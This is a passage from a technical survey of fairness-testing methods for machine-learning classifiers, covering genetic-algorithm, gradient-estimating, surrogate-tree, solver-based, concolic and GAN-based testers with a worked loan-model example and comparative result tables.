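2. **Selection.** Draw a new population of the same size, choosing each input with a probability proportional to its fitness. The fittest inputs can appear several times.
3. **Crossover.** Pair up inputs at random and, at a rate of 0.9, swap a run of neighbouring attributes between them.
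4. **Mutation.** Give each unprotected attribute a 5% chance of changing to another value.
5. **Pair check.** Test every input in the population and save the new discriminatory ones.

To see what the fitness measures, suppose the example loan model turns an applicant's margin m into an approval probability of 1/(1 + e^−(m + 0.5)) and approves anyone above 50%. For applicants without collateral, this gives:

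| Income | Probability, gender 0 | Probability, gender 1 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 18% | 38% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 38% | 62% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 62% | 82% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 97% | 99% | 0.02 |

Selection favours an applicant with income 5 over one with income 2 by about five to one, so the population moves towards the decision boundary. For applicants with collateral, the fitness also peaks there, at a debt of 6. Both effects depend on the S-shaped curve that turns margins into probabilities. If the model returned the margin itself, gender would change it by exactly one point for every applicant, so selection would be no better than chance.

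Crossover can move an input a long way in one step. If two applicants with income 5 and no collateral swap debts of 1 and 9, both remain discriminatory. Crossover works less well between applicants of different kinds. If one has income 5, debt 2 and no collateral, and the other has income 7, debt 6 and collateral, swapping their incomes leaves only one of them discriminatory, and swapping their collateral leaves neither discriminatory.

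The fitness shows which inputs are promising but not which attribute to change or in which direction, so it gives weaker guidance than the input-specific guidance ADF gets from gradients. Computing it takes few queries; for a protected attribute with two values, it uses the same two as the pair check.

### One hour with each tester

The 2022 experiments ran each tester for one hour per model and averaged the results over 30 runs. The table shows how many discriminatory instances each tester found in a five-layer neural network, with the success rate in brackets.

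| Data and protected attribute | Aequitas | Symbolic Generation | ADF | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 1,107 (9.0%) | 1,530 (36.5%) | 21,795 (54.3%) | 29,467 (67.8%) |
| Adult, race | 551 (2.5%) | 588 (13.5%) | 8,097 (17.1%) | 30,171 (33.4%) |
| Adult, gender | 1,797 (2.1%) | 871 (12.3%) | 24,974 (21.5%) | 141,049 (28.7%) |
| Bank Marketing, age | 2,915 (19.7%) | 2,592 (68.6%) | 11,852 (43.4%) | 27,099 (57.9%) |
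| German Credit, age | 5,146 (43.8%) | 4,659 (60.5%) | 5,957 (27.5%) | 34,048 (73.4%) |
| German Credit, gender | 1,596 (4.2%) | 1,321 (17.5%) | 8,052 (12.9%) | 65,009 (23.1%) |

In total, ExpGA found four times as many discriminatory instances as ADF, even though ADF uses the model's gradients. Most of this lead came from speed, as ExpGA tested 3.2 times as many inputs in the hour but its overall success rate was only 1.3 times ADF's.

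ExpGA also works on models without gradients. On a support vector machine trained on Bank Marketing, it found 29,574 discriminatory instances, while Aequitas found 41. Its lead was smaller on random forests trained on German Credit. There, Symbolic Generation had a higher success rate than ExpGA for both age and gender but tested fewer inputs.

The genetic algorithm contributed more than the seeds did. When random exploration replaced it and the seeds stayed the same, the success rate never exceeded 6%, and each discriminatory instance took about six times as long to find.

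They also retrained the neural networks after adding discriminatory instances equal to 10% of the dataset. This fixed the known cases much more thoroughly than the rest of the input space. Of 1,000 known instances per setting, between 0.1% and 8.4% were still discriminatory afterwards, but when ExpGA searched the retrained networks again, its success rate was between 11% and 54%.

### Better seeds for existing testers

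A study from the same year, *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, kept the search methods and changed only the seeds. Its method, I&D, trains a second model on a copy of the training data with different protected attribute values but the same labels. When the two models give different predictions for a record, the protected attribute probably affects the prediction, so I&D runs the pair check on that record.

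In the loan model, this works perfectly. Switching every applicant's gender in the training data produces a mirror-image model that approves applicants without collateral if income + (1 − gender) ≥ 6. The two models disagree only at an income of 5 for applicants without collateral and at a debt of 6 for applicants with it. The profiles on which they disagree are exactly the 20 discriminatory ones.

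On real models, an average of 41.5% of the seeds that I&D chose were discriminatory, compared with 11.2% of seeds from clustered data and 4.1% of random ones. I&D then groups the discriminatory records by their SHAP values, which measure how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, and takes seeds from each group in turn.

The next table gives the average number of instances that four testers found with their usual seeds and with seeds from I&D. Each run allowed up to 100 seeds and 100 local changes per seed.

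| Tester | Usual seeds | I&D seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| Symbolic Generation | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

Aequitas gained by far the most. With its own seeds, it found 3% as many instances as ADF, but when both used I&D, it found 76% as many. Much of its usual deficit therefore comes from starting with too few discriminatory inputs. However, I&D needs the training data and enough knowledge of the model to train a similar one, so someone who can only send queries can't use it.

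Quan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm in the global search to get more seeds without that knowledge. Their tester, GRFT, makes 100 variants of a record and evolves them for up to ten generations. Once a generation contains discriminatory inputs, GRFT keeps all of them as seeds. From 1,000 records per setting, it produced 3,848 seeds on average, while ADF produced 361.

GRFT then makes random local changes, which allowed random and gradient-guided local search to be compared after the same global search, as ADF's own experiments had not done. On Adult, with 100 local changes per seed, random changes led to 13,079 discriminatory instances and EIDIG's gradients to 23,039, or 1.8 times as many. The random version took 1.8 seconds and the guided version 706 seconds. ADF had found 2.4 times as many instances as Aequitas from identical seeds, and since that gap is larger, part of it may reflect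 Aequitas's own flaws.

### How MAFT estimates a gradient

MAFT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the two-phase search of EIDIG, ADF's faster successor, but replaces the gradients with estimates. If f is the model's score, a tester can estimate the gradient for one attribute by raising and lowering that attribute by a small amount h:

g ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

This works because, for a smooth function,

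f(x ± h) = f(x) ± h·f′(x) + ½h²·f″(x) ± …

Subtracting the expansion of f(x − h) from that of f(x + h) cancels f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing the result by 2h gives f′(x) plus an error that shrinks with h². Researchers call this estimate a zero-order gradient because it uses only values of f.

MAFT uses a cheaper, one-sided version:

g ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h.

The error of a one-sided difference shrinks only in proportion to the step size h, but every attribute can share the query f(x). An input with n attributes therefore needs n + 1 queries instead of the 2n needed for central differences. The search needs gradients for both members of a pair, which doubles the number of queries.

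| Data | Attributes | Two-sided, one input | One-sided, one input | One-sided, both members of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example loan model | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Adult | 12 | 24 | 13 | 26 |
| German Credit | 24 | 48 | 25 | 50 |
| MEPS medical survey | 137 | 274 | 138 | 276 |

The attribute counts for the real datasets come from Wang and colleagues. MAFT sends all the changed copies of an input to the model as one batch. On a graphics card, this takes little longer than a single query, but a company that charges per prediction would still charge for every copy.

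In theory, a smaller h gives a better estimate. Wang and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10 and found that MAFT did worse than ADF at 10⁻⁶ or below, where rounding errors obscure the differences in score. Above 10⁻⁵, the results were fairly stable, although the success rate fell at h = 10. They recommend h = 1, the smallest possible change to an attribute coded in whole numbers.

When h = 1 and the protected attribute has two values, the gradient queries also serve as pair checks. To estimate the effect of income, MAFT raises it by one for both the man and the woman in a pair, so the same two queries test the neighbouring profile. On Adult, the 26 queries cover the original profile and 11 neighbours. The published algorithm uses only the scores and does not save any discriminatory neighbours it finds along the way. A tester with few queries could save them and so find more discriminatory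 cases with the same queries.

### Why MAFT needs scores

If the model returns the margin, then with h = 1 the estimates for the loan applicant with income 3, debt 2, no collateral and gender 0 are 1 for income and 0 for debt. The estimates are the same with gender 1, so MAFT raises income.

Collateral is harder because it has only two values. Adding it moves the margin from −3 to 3, so the estimate is 6. MAFT's global search changes every unprotected attribute whose estimated direction is the same for both members of the pair. It would therefore add collateral and raise income in the same step. The model would then approve both versions, so the search would have skipped the discriminatory region.

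Now suppose the model returns only a label, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Raising this applicant's income or debt by one leaves the label at 0, so both estimates are zero. Among applicants with gender 0, such a change affects the label only for those with income 5 and no collateral, or debt 5 and collateral. They make up 10% of profiles. For the other 90%, both estimates are zero and give MAFT no information about income or debt.

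At income 4 without collateral, one more point of income changes the label for gender 1 but not for gender 0. The two estimates differ, so MAFT does not change income, even though raising it by one point would produce a discriminatory profile. When a model gives no scores, Wang and colleagues suggest using 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the other, but they call this a coarse solution and leave better ones to future work.

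MAFT and ExpGA need the model's scores, so they are black-box testers in a narrower sense than Themis and Aequitas, which need only labels. A bank testing a model it has bought may well receive scores, but an outsider who submits loan applications may see only the decisions. MAFT and ExpGA also start from records in the dataset.

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT only on fully connected neural networks, but they expect it to work on models whose scores change smoothly almost everywhere. In a random forest, the score stays flat until an attribute crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so with a very small h, MAFT would usually estimate a slope of zero. ExpGA avoids this problem because it compares scores without estimating a slope.

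### How MAFT compares with other testers

Wang and colleagues ran MAFT on networks trained on seven datasets, with 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The search used up to 1,000 records and made 1,000 local changes from each seed. The table shows MAFT's average results relative to three other testers.

| Compared with | Access | Instances found by MAFT | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|
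| Aequitas | Black-box | 14.7 times as many | 28% fewer |
| ADF | White-box | 8% more | 71% more |
| EIDIG | White-box | 6% more | 16% fewer |

MAFT, ADF and EIDIG found slightly different numbers of instances, but the differences were not statistically significant. MAFT therefore matched the white-box testers without access to the network. Its estimated gradients were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 on most of the benchmarks (1 means that two gradients point in the same direction). In a smaller trial, MAFT found almost four times as many instances as Symbolic Generation.

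Wang and colleagues did not compare MAFT with ExpGA. They also measured running times with a neural network on their own computer, where queries take almost no time.

For gender on Adult, each round of MAFT's global search uses up to 26 queries, as many as 13 random pair checks. Zhang and colleagues measured a discriminatory share of 3.1% in this setting, at which random sampling finds a seed every 65 queries on average. That is enough for only two and a half rounds of MAFT. At a share of 0.33%, random sampling needs about 600 queries per seed, enough for 23 rounds. Gradient estimates are therefore most useful in the global search when discrimination is rare.

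In the local search, MAFT can spread its gradient queries over many tests. It calculates new gradients only after five successful changes in a row, and returns to the seed's stored values after a failure. At a success rate of 50%, five successes in a row take 62 tests on average. New gradients for a pair on Adult need 24 queries beyond the pair check, so they add about 0.4 queries to the two that each test already requires. The guidance is worth these extra queries if it nearly doubles the number of instances found, as it did for Quan and colleagues.

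### Comparisons at equal budgets

The ranking of these testers depends on whether researchers give them equal time or equal numbers of starting records. ExpGA beat ADF when both had an hour. When Quan and colleagues gave each tester 1,000 starting records, ExpGA found 13,827 instances on average and ADF found 140,958. ExpGA ran for about six hours per setting, so lack of time does not explain the result. Quan and colleagues attribute it to ExpGA's seeds. But for race on Adult, ExpGA found only 33 instances in their experiment, compared with about 30,000 in one hour in its developers' experiment. This gap suggests that the networks or the settings also differed.

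GRFT found the most instances in the same experiment, about twice as many as ADF averaged over the five datasets, and took 68 seconds per setting. With 1,000 local changes per seed, it ran about 3.8 million local tests, compared with 361,000 for ADF. About 8% of GRFT's tests led to a new instance, compared with 41% of ADF's. GRFT's approach therefore suits a model that takes little compute to run.

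Du and Chen had each tester generate 10,000 distinct inputs. They also included NeuronFair, a white-box method that uses the activity of individual neurons, and BREAM, another black-box method. The table shows success rates on Adult for a five-layer network and a logistic regression, before Du and Chen added their own technique.

| Model and protected attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | Symbolic Generation | ExpGA | BREAM |
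|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, gender | 27.2% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 22.6% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Network, race | 33.6% | 36.2% | 38.0% | 22.0% | 22.2% | 28.5% |
| Network, age | 30.6% | 31.4% | 33.6% | 23.1% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Logistic regression, gender | 17.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Logistic regression, race | 17.2% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 16.3% |
| Logistic regression, age | 15.5% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 15.1% |

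On the network, the three white-box testers averaged 33% and the three black-box testers 25%. This advantage is real but far smaller than the tenfold gap between ADF and ExpGA in Quan and colleagues' experiment. On logistic regression, where Du and Chen adapted the white-box testers to use the model's coefficients, the averages were 17% and 16%. This fits the earlier argument that input-specific guidance matters little when each attribute has the same weight for everyone.

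Methods that generate the same number of inputs can still make different numbers of queries, because the count leaves out the queries that Symbolic Generation uses to build its trees and ExpGA uses for its LIME explanations. Neither Du and Chen nor Quan and colleagues included MAFT, whose gradient queries would not be counted either.

*Cobweb* (Guo, Zhao and Song, 2025) compares black-box testers under fixed query budgets. Its own tester, also called Cobweb, is a genetic algorithm that rewards inputs both for discrimination and for lying in sparsely explored parts of the input space. On seven tabular datasets, it was on average about 1.6 times as effective as earlier testers and 2.9 times as efficient. It also scored higher on three measures of diversity, so its advantage did not come only from finding more near-copies.

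*ChiGA* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops LIME from ExpGA, which avoids the queries LIME needs for each record. It instead ranks the attributes once for the whole dataset, using a chi-squared test of how strongly each is associated with the model's output, and uses that ranking to decide which attributes to mutate. This brings back the problem of using the same priorities for all inputs.

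## Approximation-guided Fairness Testing and other later uses of trees and solvers

Approximation-guided Fairness Testing (AFT), a black-box tester that Zhao, Toda and Kitamura introduced in 2024, generates its tests from decision trees that each describe the whole model. A single tree can contain different conditions for different kinds of applicant, so AFT avoids applying one ranking of attributes to every input, as ChiGA does, or fitting a new tree around each input, as Symbolic Generation does.

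### One tree for the whole model

To build a global surrogate, a tester fits a tree to the model's decisions on inputs from across the input space, not just near one person. The labels have to come from the model because the tree should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

The lower branches of a surrogate tree are hard to fit because few inputs reach them. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses the TREPAN algorithm, which starts from the training records and generates extra random inputs when too few reach a node. The paper uses the tree to define coverage, meaning how much of the model's decision logic a set of tests reaches.

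A global tree can save many queries because one tree can supply many tests, whereas Symbolic Generation has to build a new tree for each. However, a global tree probably needs more training data than a local one because it covers more of the model's behaviour, and even then it may approximate it poorly. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, acknowledge that a single tree often fails to capture complex models such as neural networks.

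### How a path becomes a test

According to *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, AFT generates tests by sampling paths from its trees. Each path is a list of conditions that ends in a decision. If a tree discriminates against someone, changing only that person's protected attributes leads to a second path with a different decision, so the same unprotected attributes satisfy both paths.

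If a tree copied the example loan model perfectly, two of its paths would be:

- no collateral, income 5, gender 0: refuse
- no collateral, income 5, gender 1: approve

Neither path restricts debt, so this one pair gives ten tests, all discriminatory. Directed search in Symbolic Generation does not use paths this way. If two paths allow different ranges, the tester uses the overlap. For example, if one allows incomes from 3 to 7 and the other from 5 to 9, the shared income must be from 5 to 7.

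As with Symbolic Generation, the result is only a candidate until the pair check on the real model confirms it.

### AFT's experiments

In its developers' experiments, AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, and the discriminatory instances it found were 1.16 times as diverse.

The code repository, toda-lab's *AFT*, contains 12 models to test: a logistic regression, a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network for each of Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. It also includes Themis and two solver-based testers for comparison. By default, each run lasts an hour, and the script repeats it 30 times.

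The instructions list five discriminatory pairs from an example run on the Adult logistic regression, with sex as the protected attribute. Each person listed differs from the one before in at least ten of the 12 unprotected attributes. A local search that changes one attribute at a time would produce much closer neighbours. In all five pairs, the model's prediction changes in the same direction, as it must in a logistic regression that gives sex a single fixed weight.

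### Verification-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim had already combined a global surrogate with a solver in verification-based testing. They first used it to check monotonicity, for example whether a higher income can ever hurt an applicant. To test fairness, the method works as follows:

1. Generate random inputs, query the model for its decisions, and train a decision tree on the results.
2. Translate the tree into logical formulas for two people. Require them to share all unprotected attributes, differ in a protected one, and receive different decisions.
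3. Give the formulas to an SMT solver, a constraint solver that handles both logical and numerical conditions. Any solution is a pair that the tree treats differently.
4. Check the pair on the real model and save it if the decisions differ.
5. If they don't, add the pair to the training data with the model's actual decisions, retrain the tree, and return to step 2.

The tester can get more than one pair from a tree by excluding each solution it has found and running the solver again, or by negating conditions along the tree's branches. A variant called Vbt-X adds random constraints that divide the solutions into small groups, which makes successive solutions more varied.

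### One round with a wrong tree

Suppose the tester has trained this tree on the example loan model:

| Path in the tree | Tree's decision | Where the loan model differs |
|---|---|---|
| No collateral, gender 0, income ≤ 5 | Refuse | Nowhere |
| No collateral, gender 0, income ≥ 6 | Approve | Nowhere |
| No collateral, gender 1, income ≤ 3 | Refuse | Nowhere |
| No collateral, gender 1, income ≥ 4 | Approve | Refuses at income 4 |
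| Collateral, debt ≤ 5 | Approve | Nowhere |
| Collateral, debt ≥ 6 | Refuse | Approves gender 1 at debt 6 |

Let i be income, d debt and c collateral, which the two people share. Their genders are g₁ and g₂, and their decisions are y₁ and y₂, with 1 for approval. For the first person, the first path becomes

(c = 0 and g₁ = 0 and i ≤ 5) → y₁ = 0.

The solver receives six such rules for each person, the allowed range of each attribute, and the conditions g₁ ≠ g₂ and y₁ ≠ y₂.

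It might return an applicant with income 4, debt 2 and no collateral. The tree refuses this applicant if gender is 0 and approves them if it is 1. The real model refuses both, since even 4 + 1 is below 6. The tester therefore adds both versions to the training data as refusals.

If retraining raises the threshold for gender 1 from 4 to 5, the tree's only remaining discriminatory instances have income 5 and no collateral. The solver returns one of these, and querying the real model confirms that it is discriminatory. In practice, one correction may not move the threshold. The new tree could instead add a condition on debt that fits only this applicant, and the tester would need further rounds to correct the tree.

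### When the solver finds nothing

If the tester excludes each confirmed pair, it will find all ten applicants with income 5 and no collateral. The solver then finds no more solutions. This proves that the tree has no further discriminatory instances, but the loan model has ten more, for applicants with collateral and a debt of 6.

The refuted pairs do not lead the tester to these applicants. The tree ignores gender for anyone with collateral, so the solver never proposes an applicant with collateral. Step 5 corrects the tree where it discriminates and the model does not, but cannot directly correct the opposite error. New random training data could reveal this error, since the tree gives the wrong decision for ten of the 200 inputs with collateral.

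A fair tree still gives an upper bound on how much the model discriminates if the tester knows how often the two disagree. Suppose the protected attribute has two values, and the tree and the model disagree on a share δ of all inputs. If the model discriminates between two versions of a person and the tree does not, the tree must disagree with the model on at least one of them. Each disagreement can therefore account for at most two discriminatory inputs, so the share of discriminatory inputs is at most 2δ.

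A tree that ignores gender and uses the loan model's thresholds for gender 0 disagrees with the model on 20 of 400 inputs, or 5%. The limit is 10%, which equals the true share.

But the tester has to estimate δ. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues consider how to assess an extracted tree's accuracy and how far to trust the tree. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error is below a set limit.

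The tree helps find discriminatory instances, but such a guarantee does not reduce the number of queries needed to show that discrimination is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.09% of inputs are discriminatory, a tester using a fair tree would need about 6,700 random queries with no disagreements. Themis would also need about 6,700 queries, enough to check about 3,300 random pairs, with no discrimination found.

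### An exact count for tree ensembles

A solver can prove more if it works on the model itself. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* pointed out in 2022 that most research on fairness verification ignored tree-based models, although they remained very popular. BoxQTE, which Zhao, Toda and Kitamura introduced in 2025, computes the exact share of discriminatory inputs for a model made of many decision trees. It needs white-box access because it reads the conditions in every tree.

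Such a model divides the input space into boxes. All inputs in a box follow the same path in every tree, so they receive the same decision. BoxQTE uses a solver to find pairs of boxes with opposite decisions where changing a protected attribute can move an input from one to the other. It then measures the parts of the boxes where this is possible. If it runs out of time, it still gives lower and upper limits for the share of inputs affected.

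Comparing black-box testers' results with the exact counts shows what the testers miss. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 50 trees, each at most three levels deep, and gave each tester an hour. COMPAS contains US court data on reoffending, and LSAC follows law students. Their results table labels the protected attribute "age" in one COMPAS and one LSAC setting, but their description of the data lists race, so the table below uses race.

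| Data and protected attribute | Share of discriminatory inputs | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | Symbolic Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.85% | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| Adult, age | 0.36% | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
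| LSAC, race | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |

AFT found the most instances in five of the seven settings and, in total, about five times as many as ExpGA. It did badly in the two settings where discrimination was rarest. For race in the LSAC data, it found none, while even random sampling with Themis found 75.

The surrogate may be the reason. If 0.09% of inputs are discriminatory, a random training set of 10,000 contains about nine of them, which may be too few for the tree to include a condition on race. A tree without such a condition makes the same prediction for inputs that differ only in race, so it yields no discriminatory pairs to test. ExpGA, which doesn't depend on a global tree, found 18,481 instances.

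In three other settings (race and gender on Adult, and gender on LSAC), none of the testers found any discrimination. BoxQTE proved that these models never discriminate on the tested attribute. Each proof took less than a tenth of a second, perhaps because none of the trees used the attribute. AFT's count was zero in both the fair and the unfair LSAC settings, so a user could not tell them apart from its results alone.

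BoxQTE took 50 seconds on average, including drawing up to a million discriminatory instances from the regions it had found. But the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the model, so BoxQTE may not be able to handle much larger models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a black-box tester could use a small ensemble as its surrogate and run BoxQTE on it to find the discriminatory regions. This might produce better tests for neural networks, though a proof would still apply only to the surrogate.

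### Concolic testing of neural networks

Concolic testing is another name for dynamic symbolic execution, the technique that Symbolic Generation adapted to surrogate trees. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) applies it to the neural network itself instead of a surrogate. The paper's tool, PyFair, needs white-box access because it reads the network's weights.

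The neural networks they tested contain many ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. Each unit therefore works like an if-statement. Once the tester fixes whether each unit is on or off, the value that decides the outcome is a linear function of the network's inputs. A solver can then look for an input that switches a chosen unit and sends the calculation down a new path.

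The simpler of two versions, which uses an existing tool called PyCT, starts from one person and lets only the protected attribute vary. PyFair lets the other attributes vary too. It joins two copies of the network into a dual network, which takes the unprotected attributes n and two sets of protected attributes, p and p′. If the first layer of the original network computes W_p·p + W_n·n + b, the first layer of the dual network computes

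W_p·p + W_n·n + b and W_p·p′ + W_n·n + b.

The later layers also run in two separate copies. A final comparison returns 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree, so searching for discrimination means searching for an input on which the dual network returns 1.

Huang and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, the first of them protected. On the seventh run, the tool finds that the network decides differently for (1, 2) and (0, 2). They then set the protected input's weights to zero, which makes the network fair by construction. After 12 runs, the tool has explored every path without finding a difference, which proves that this version never discriminates.

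### What the concolic tests found

The experiments covered networks for Adult, Bank Marketing and German Credit.

| Networks | Protected attributes | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 benchmark networks | One | PyCT, from 1,500 people | Discrimination in 23 |
| 17 of the benchmark networks | Two or three together | PyFair | Discrimination in 15 |
| One Adult network and three retrained versions | Three together | PyFair | Discrimination in all four |
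| Five German Credit networks made fair by construction | Age | PyFair | Two proved fair, three unresolved |

Fairify, an earlier verifier that splits the problem into smaller parts, found discrimination in 19 of the 25 benchmark networks. PyCT found it in 18 of those 19 and in five others. However, Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds, while some PyCT runs took far longer. Two of PyCT's five additional finds took more than 1,800 seconds, although the tools measure time slightly differently.

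Random checks on people from the dataset had found no discrimination in six of these networks. PyCT found it in four of the six, and Fairify found it in those four and one more. The random checks tried only one new protected value per person, so they could miss someone whose outcome changes only at certain ages.

PyCT's version is a slow way to run a pair check, though, when the protected attribute has few values. On one German Credit network, it tested 1,500 people for discrimination by sex in a recorded time of about 14.5 hours and found none. If sex has two values, ordinary pair checks would decide the same cases with 3,000 queries.

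PyFair's wider search can also be slow where discrimination is common. Retraining with instances from ADF or EIDIG had lowered the share of discriminatory cases in random samples from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network, but took four to seven hours. At a share of 1%, checking 299 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

### What it takes to prove a network fair

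Unlike random sampling, PyFair can, in principle, prove that discrimination is absent. To do so, it must explore every possible path, and its formulas must describe the network's decisions and the permitted inputs exactly. Even then, the proof applies to the mathematical description and may not cover rounding in the software that runs the network.

The formulas don't have to reproduce every calculation. Many networks end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability and is awkward for a solver. In the experiments on fair networks, Huang and colleagues left out the sigmoid and compared the score directly with the decision threshold, which leaves the decision unchanged.

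The number of paths is harder to deal with. A network with 20 ReLU units has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) on/off combinations. Its dual network has 40 units and up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations. Many of these are impossible, but the solver still has to rule them out.

PyFair proved two networks fair, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798, just under the 1,800-second limit. It ran out of time on the other three, which generated more conditions at the start of the search. A timeout does not show whether a network is fair, and neither does a search that finds no discrimination but stops before covering every path. These networks were also unusually easy to judge, since anyone who could read the weights would see that age had no effect.

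A tester with white-box access can combine solvers with randomized search. HyFair, which Akash and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses solvers to certify that a model is fair where no counterexample exists, and randomized search to find severe discrimination that would take too much computation to find with solvers alone.

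## Latent Imitator and causal perturbation: are the generated people plausible?

Testers that change attributes independently can create people who could not exist. In the Adult data, one column gives a person's sex and another their role in the household, such as "husband" or "wife". As *Fairness Invariants* points out, changing a husband's sex requires changing his role to "wife". The ordinary pair check keeps every other attribute fixed, so it produces a woman whose role is still "husband". The search can also generate implausible people before the pair check begins, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan, an example from *Latent Imitator*. If nobody like this will ever apply, it is unclear what the test reveals about the model.

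### What an impossible person can prove

Suppose a model approves husbands recorded as male and wives recorded as female, but refuses anyone whose sex and role conflict. The pair check would count every husband and wife as a discriminatory instance, although the model treats real husbands and wives alike. This is correct by the check's definition, since only sex changed, but it doesn't show how the model treats women. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, warn that changing sensitive attributes can lead to unrealistic tests and false positives.

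The usual reply is that an impossible input can still expose a faulty rule. If a model ignored gender, changing the gender in any input would not change its decision. A program that lends to 10-year-old boys but not to 10-year-old girls must use gender somewhere, and its developers would want to know where.

Whether the objection holds depends on the purpose of the test. One impossible person is enough to prove that a model uses a protected attribute, so the reply holds when that is the goal. The objection holds when the goal is to measure how often discrimination affects applicants, because people who cannot exist do not belong in the sample. It also has force when developers collect instances for retraining, since a model trained on impossible people may not improve for real ones.

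Results in *Latent Imitator* show how much the measured rate of discrimination depends on the choice of sample. The table compares the share of discriminatory instances among random inputs with the share among records in the dataset, for the same neural networks.

| Data and protected attribute | Random inputs | Dataset records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.13% | 16.31% |
| Adult, age | 10.72% | 26.92% |
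| Bank Marketing, age | 25.79% | 27.94% |
| German Credit, gender | 14.09% | 15.50% |
| German Credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% |
| MEPS medical survey, gender | 7.78% | 11.72% |

On the Adult data, the strange inputs produced by random sampling made discrimination look less than half as common as it was. This is probably because random combinations of attributes are often so extreme that changing the person's race or age doesn't change the network's decision. Real records more often lie close to the decision boundary.

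### How Latent Imitator works

Latent Imitator, a 2023 black-box tester, learns what real records look like before it searches for discrimination. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an artificial record, and the discriminator is trained to tell artificial records from real ones. As the discriminator improves, training pushes the generator to produce records that combine attributes more realistically.

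The list of random numbers is called a latent vector, and all possible lists together form the latent space. A small move in this space can change several attributes at once, in a combination that fits the data. Latent Imitator searches there instead of changing the attributes directly:

1. Draw a million latent vectors at random, turn each into a record, and query the model.
2. Keep the vectors whose records the model classifies with a score above 0.7. Resample them so that both decisions are equally common.
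3. Fit a flat boundary between the two decisions in the latent space.
4. Move each of the million original vectors straight to this boundary.
5. Turn the moved vector into a record and run the pair check. If the record is not discriminatory, try a point slightly to either side of the boundary, and stop at the first hit.

The boundary has the equation w·z + b = 0, where z is a latent vector and w, scaled to length 1, is the direction that leads most directly from one decision to the other. The distance from z to the boundary is w·z + b, so the move in step 4 is

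z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.

The two side points are z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w. This single calculation replaces the repeated small steps of ADF and MAFT. Like MAFT, Latent Imitator needs sample data and the model's scores. It also makes a million queries before it checks its first pair.

In the example loan model, suppose that applicants without collateral usually have debts of about half their income. A simple generator could round a single latent number z to get the income, then halve the income and round down to get the debt. For gender 0, the model refuses incomes up to 5 and approves incomes from 6, so the boundary is at z = 5.5. At that point the generator produces an income of 6, and the model approves both genders. The side point at 5.8 gives the same income, but the one at 5.2 gives an income of 5 and a debt of 2, which is a discriminatory instance. The search cannot produce an income of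 5 with a debt of 9, because the generator has learned to make debts about half of income. A real latent space has many dimensions, so different starting points lead to different people along the boundary.

The side points roughly doubled the number of instances found on neural networks. Fitting the boundary had a larger effect. On the Adult data, a search near the fitted boundary found 56,637 instances on average, compared with 8,418 near a random boundary.

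### The changed copy can still be impossible

Latent Imitator's generator makes only one record in each pair realistic. On tabular data, the method generates a complete record and then changes the protected attribute directly, so a realistic record of a husband becomes one of a woman still listed as a husband. The generator makes records like the 10-year-old borrower unlikely, but it doesn't prevent these inconsistent copies.

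*Latent Imitator* argues that protected attributes are not significantly correlated with other attributes in its datasets, and reports average correlations of 0.05 to 0.10. An average over many attributes can hide one very strong relationship, such as the one between sex and being a husband.

The method works differently on photographs, which have no gender column to change. It fits a second boundary in the latent space, between men and women, and moves each vector to the mirror-image point on the other side. In an hour, it found about 5,000 discriminatory instances in 50,000 tests of a network that detects smiles. The network tended to predict smiles for women and not for men. Moving the vector avoids mismatched copies, but it can also change anything else that correlates with gender in the training photographs. If women smile more often in those photographs, the female version of a face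 may really be smiling more than the male version.

### Measuring naturalness

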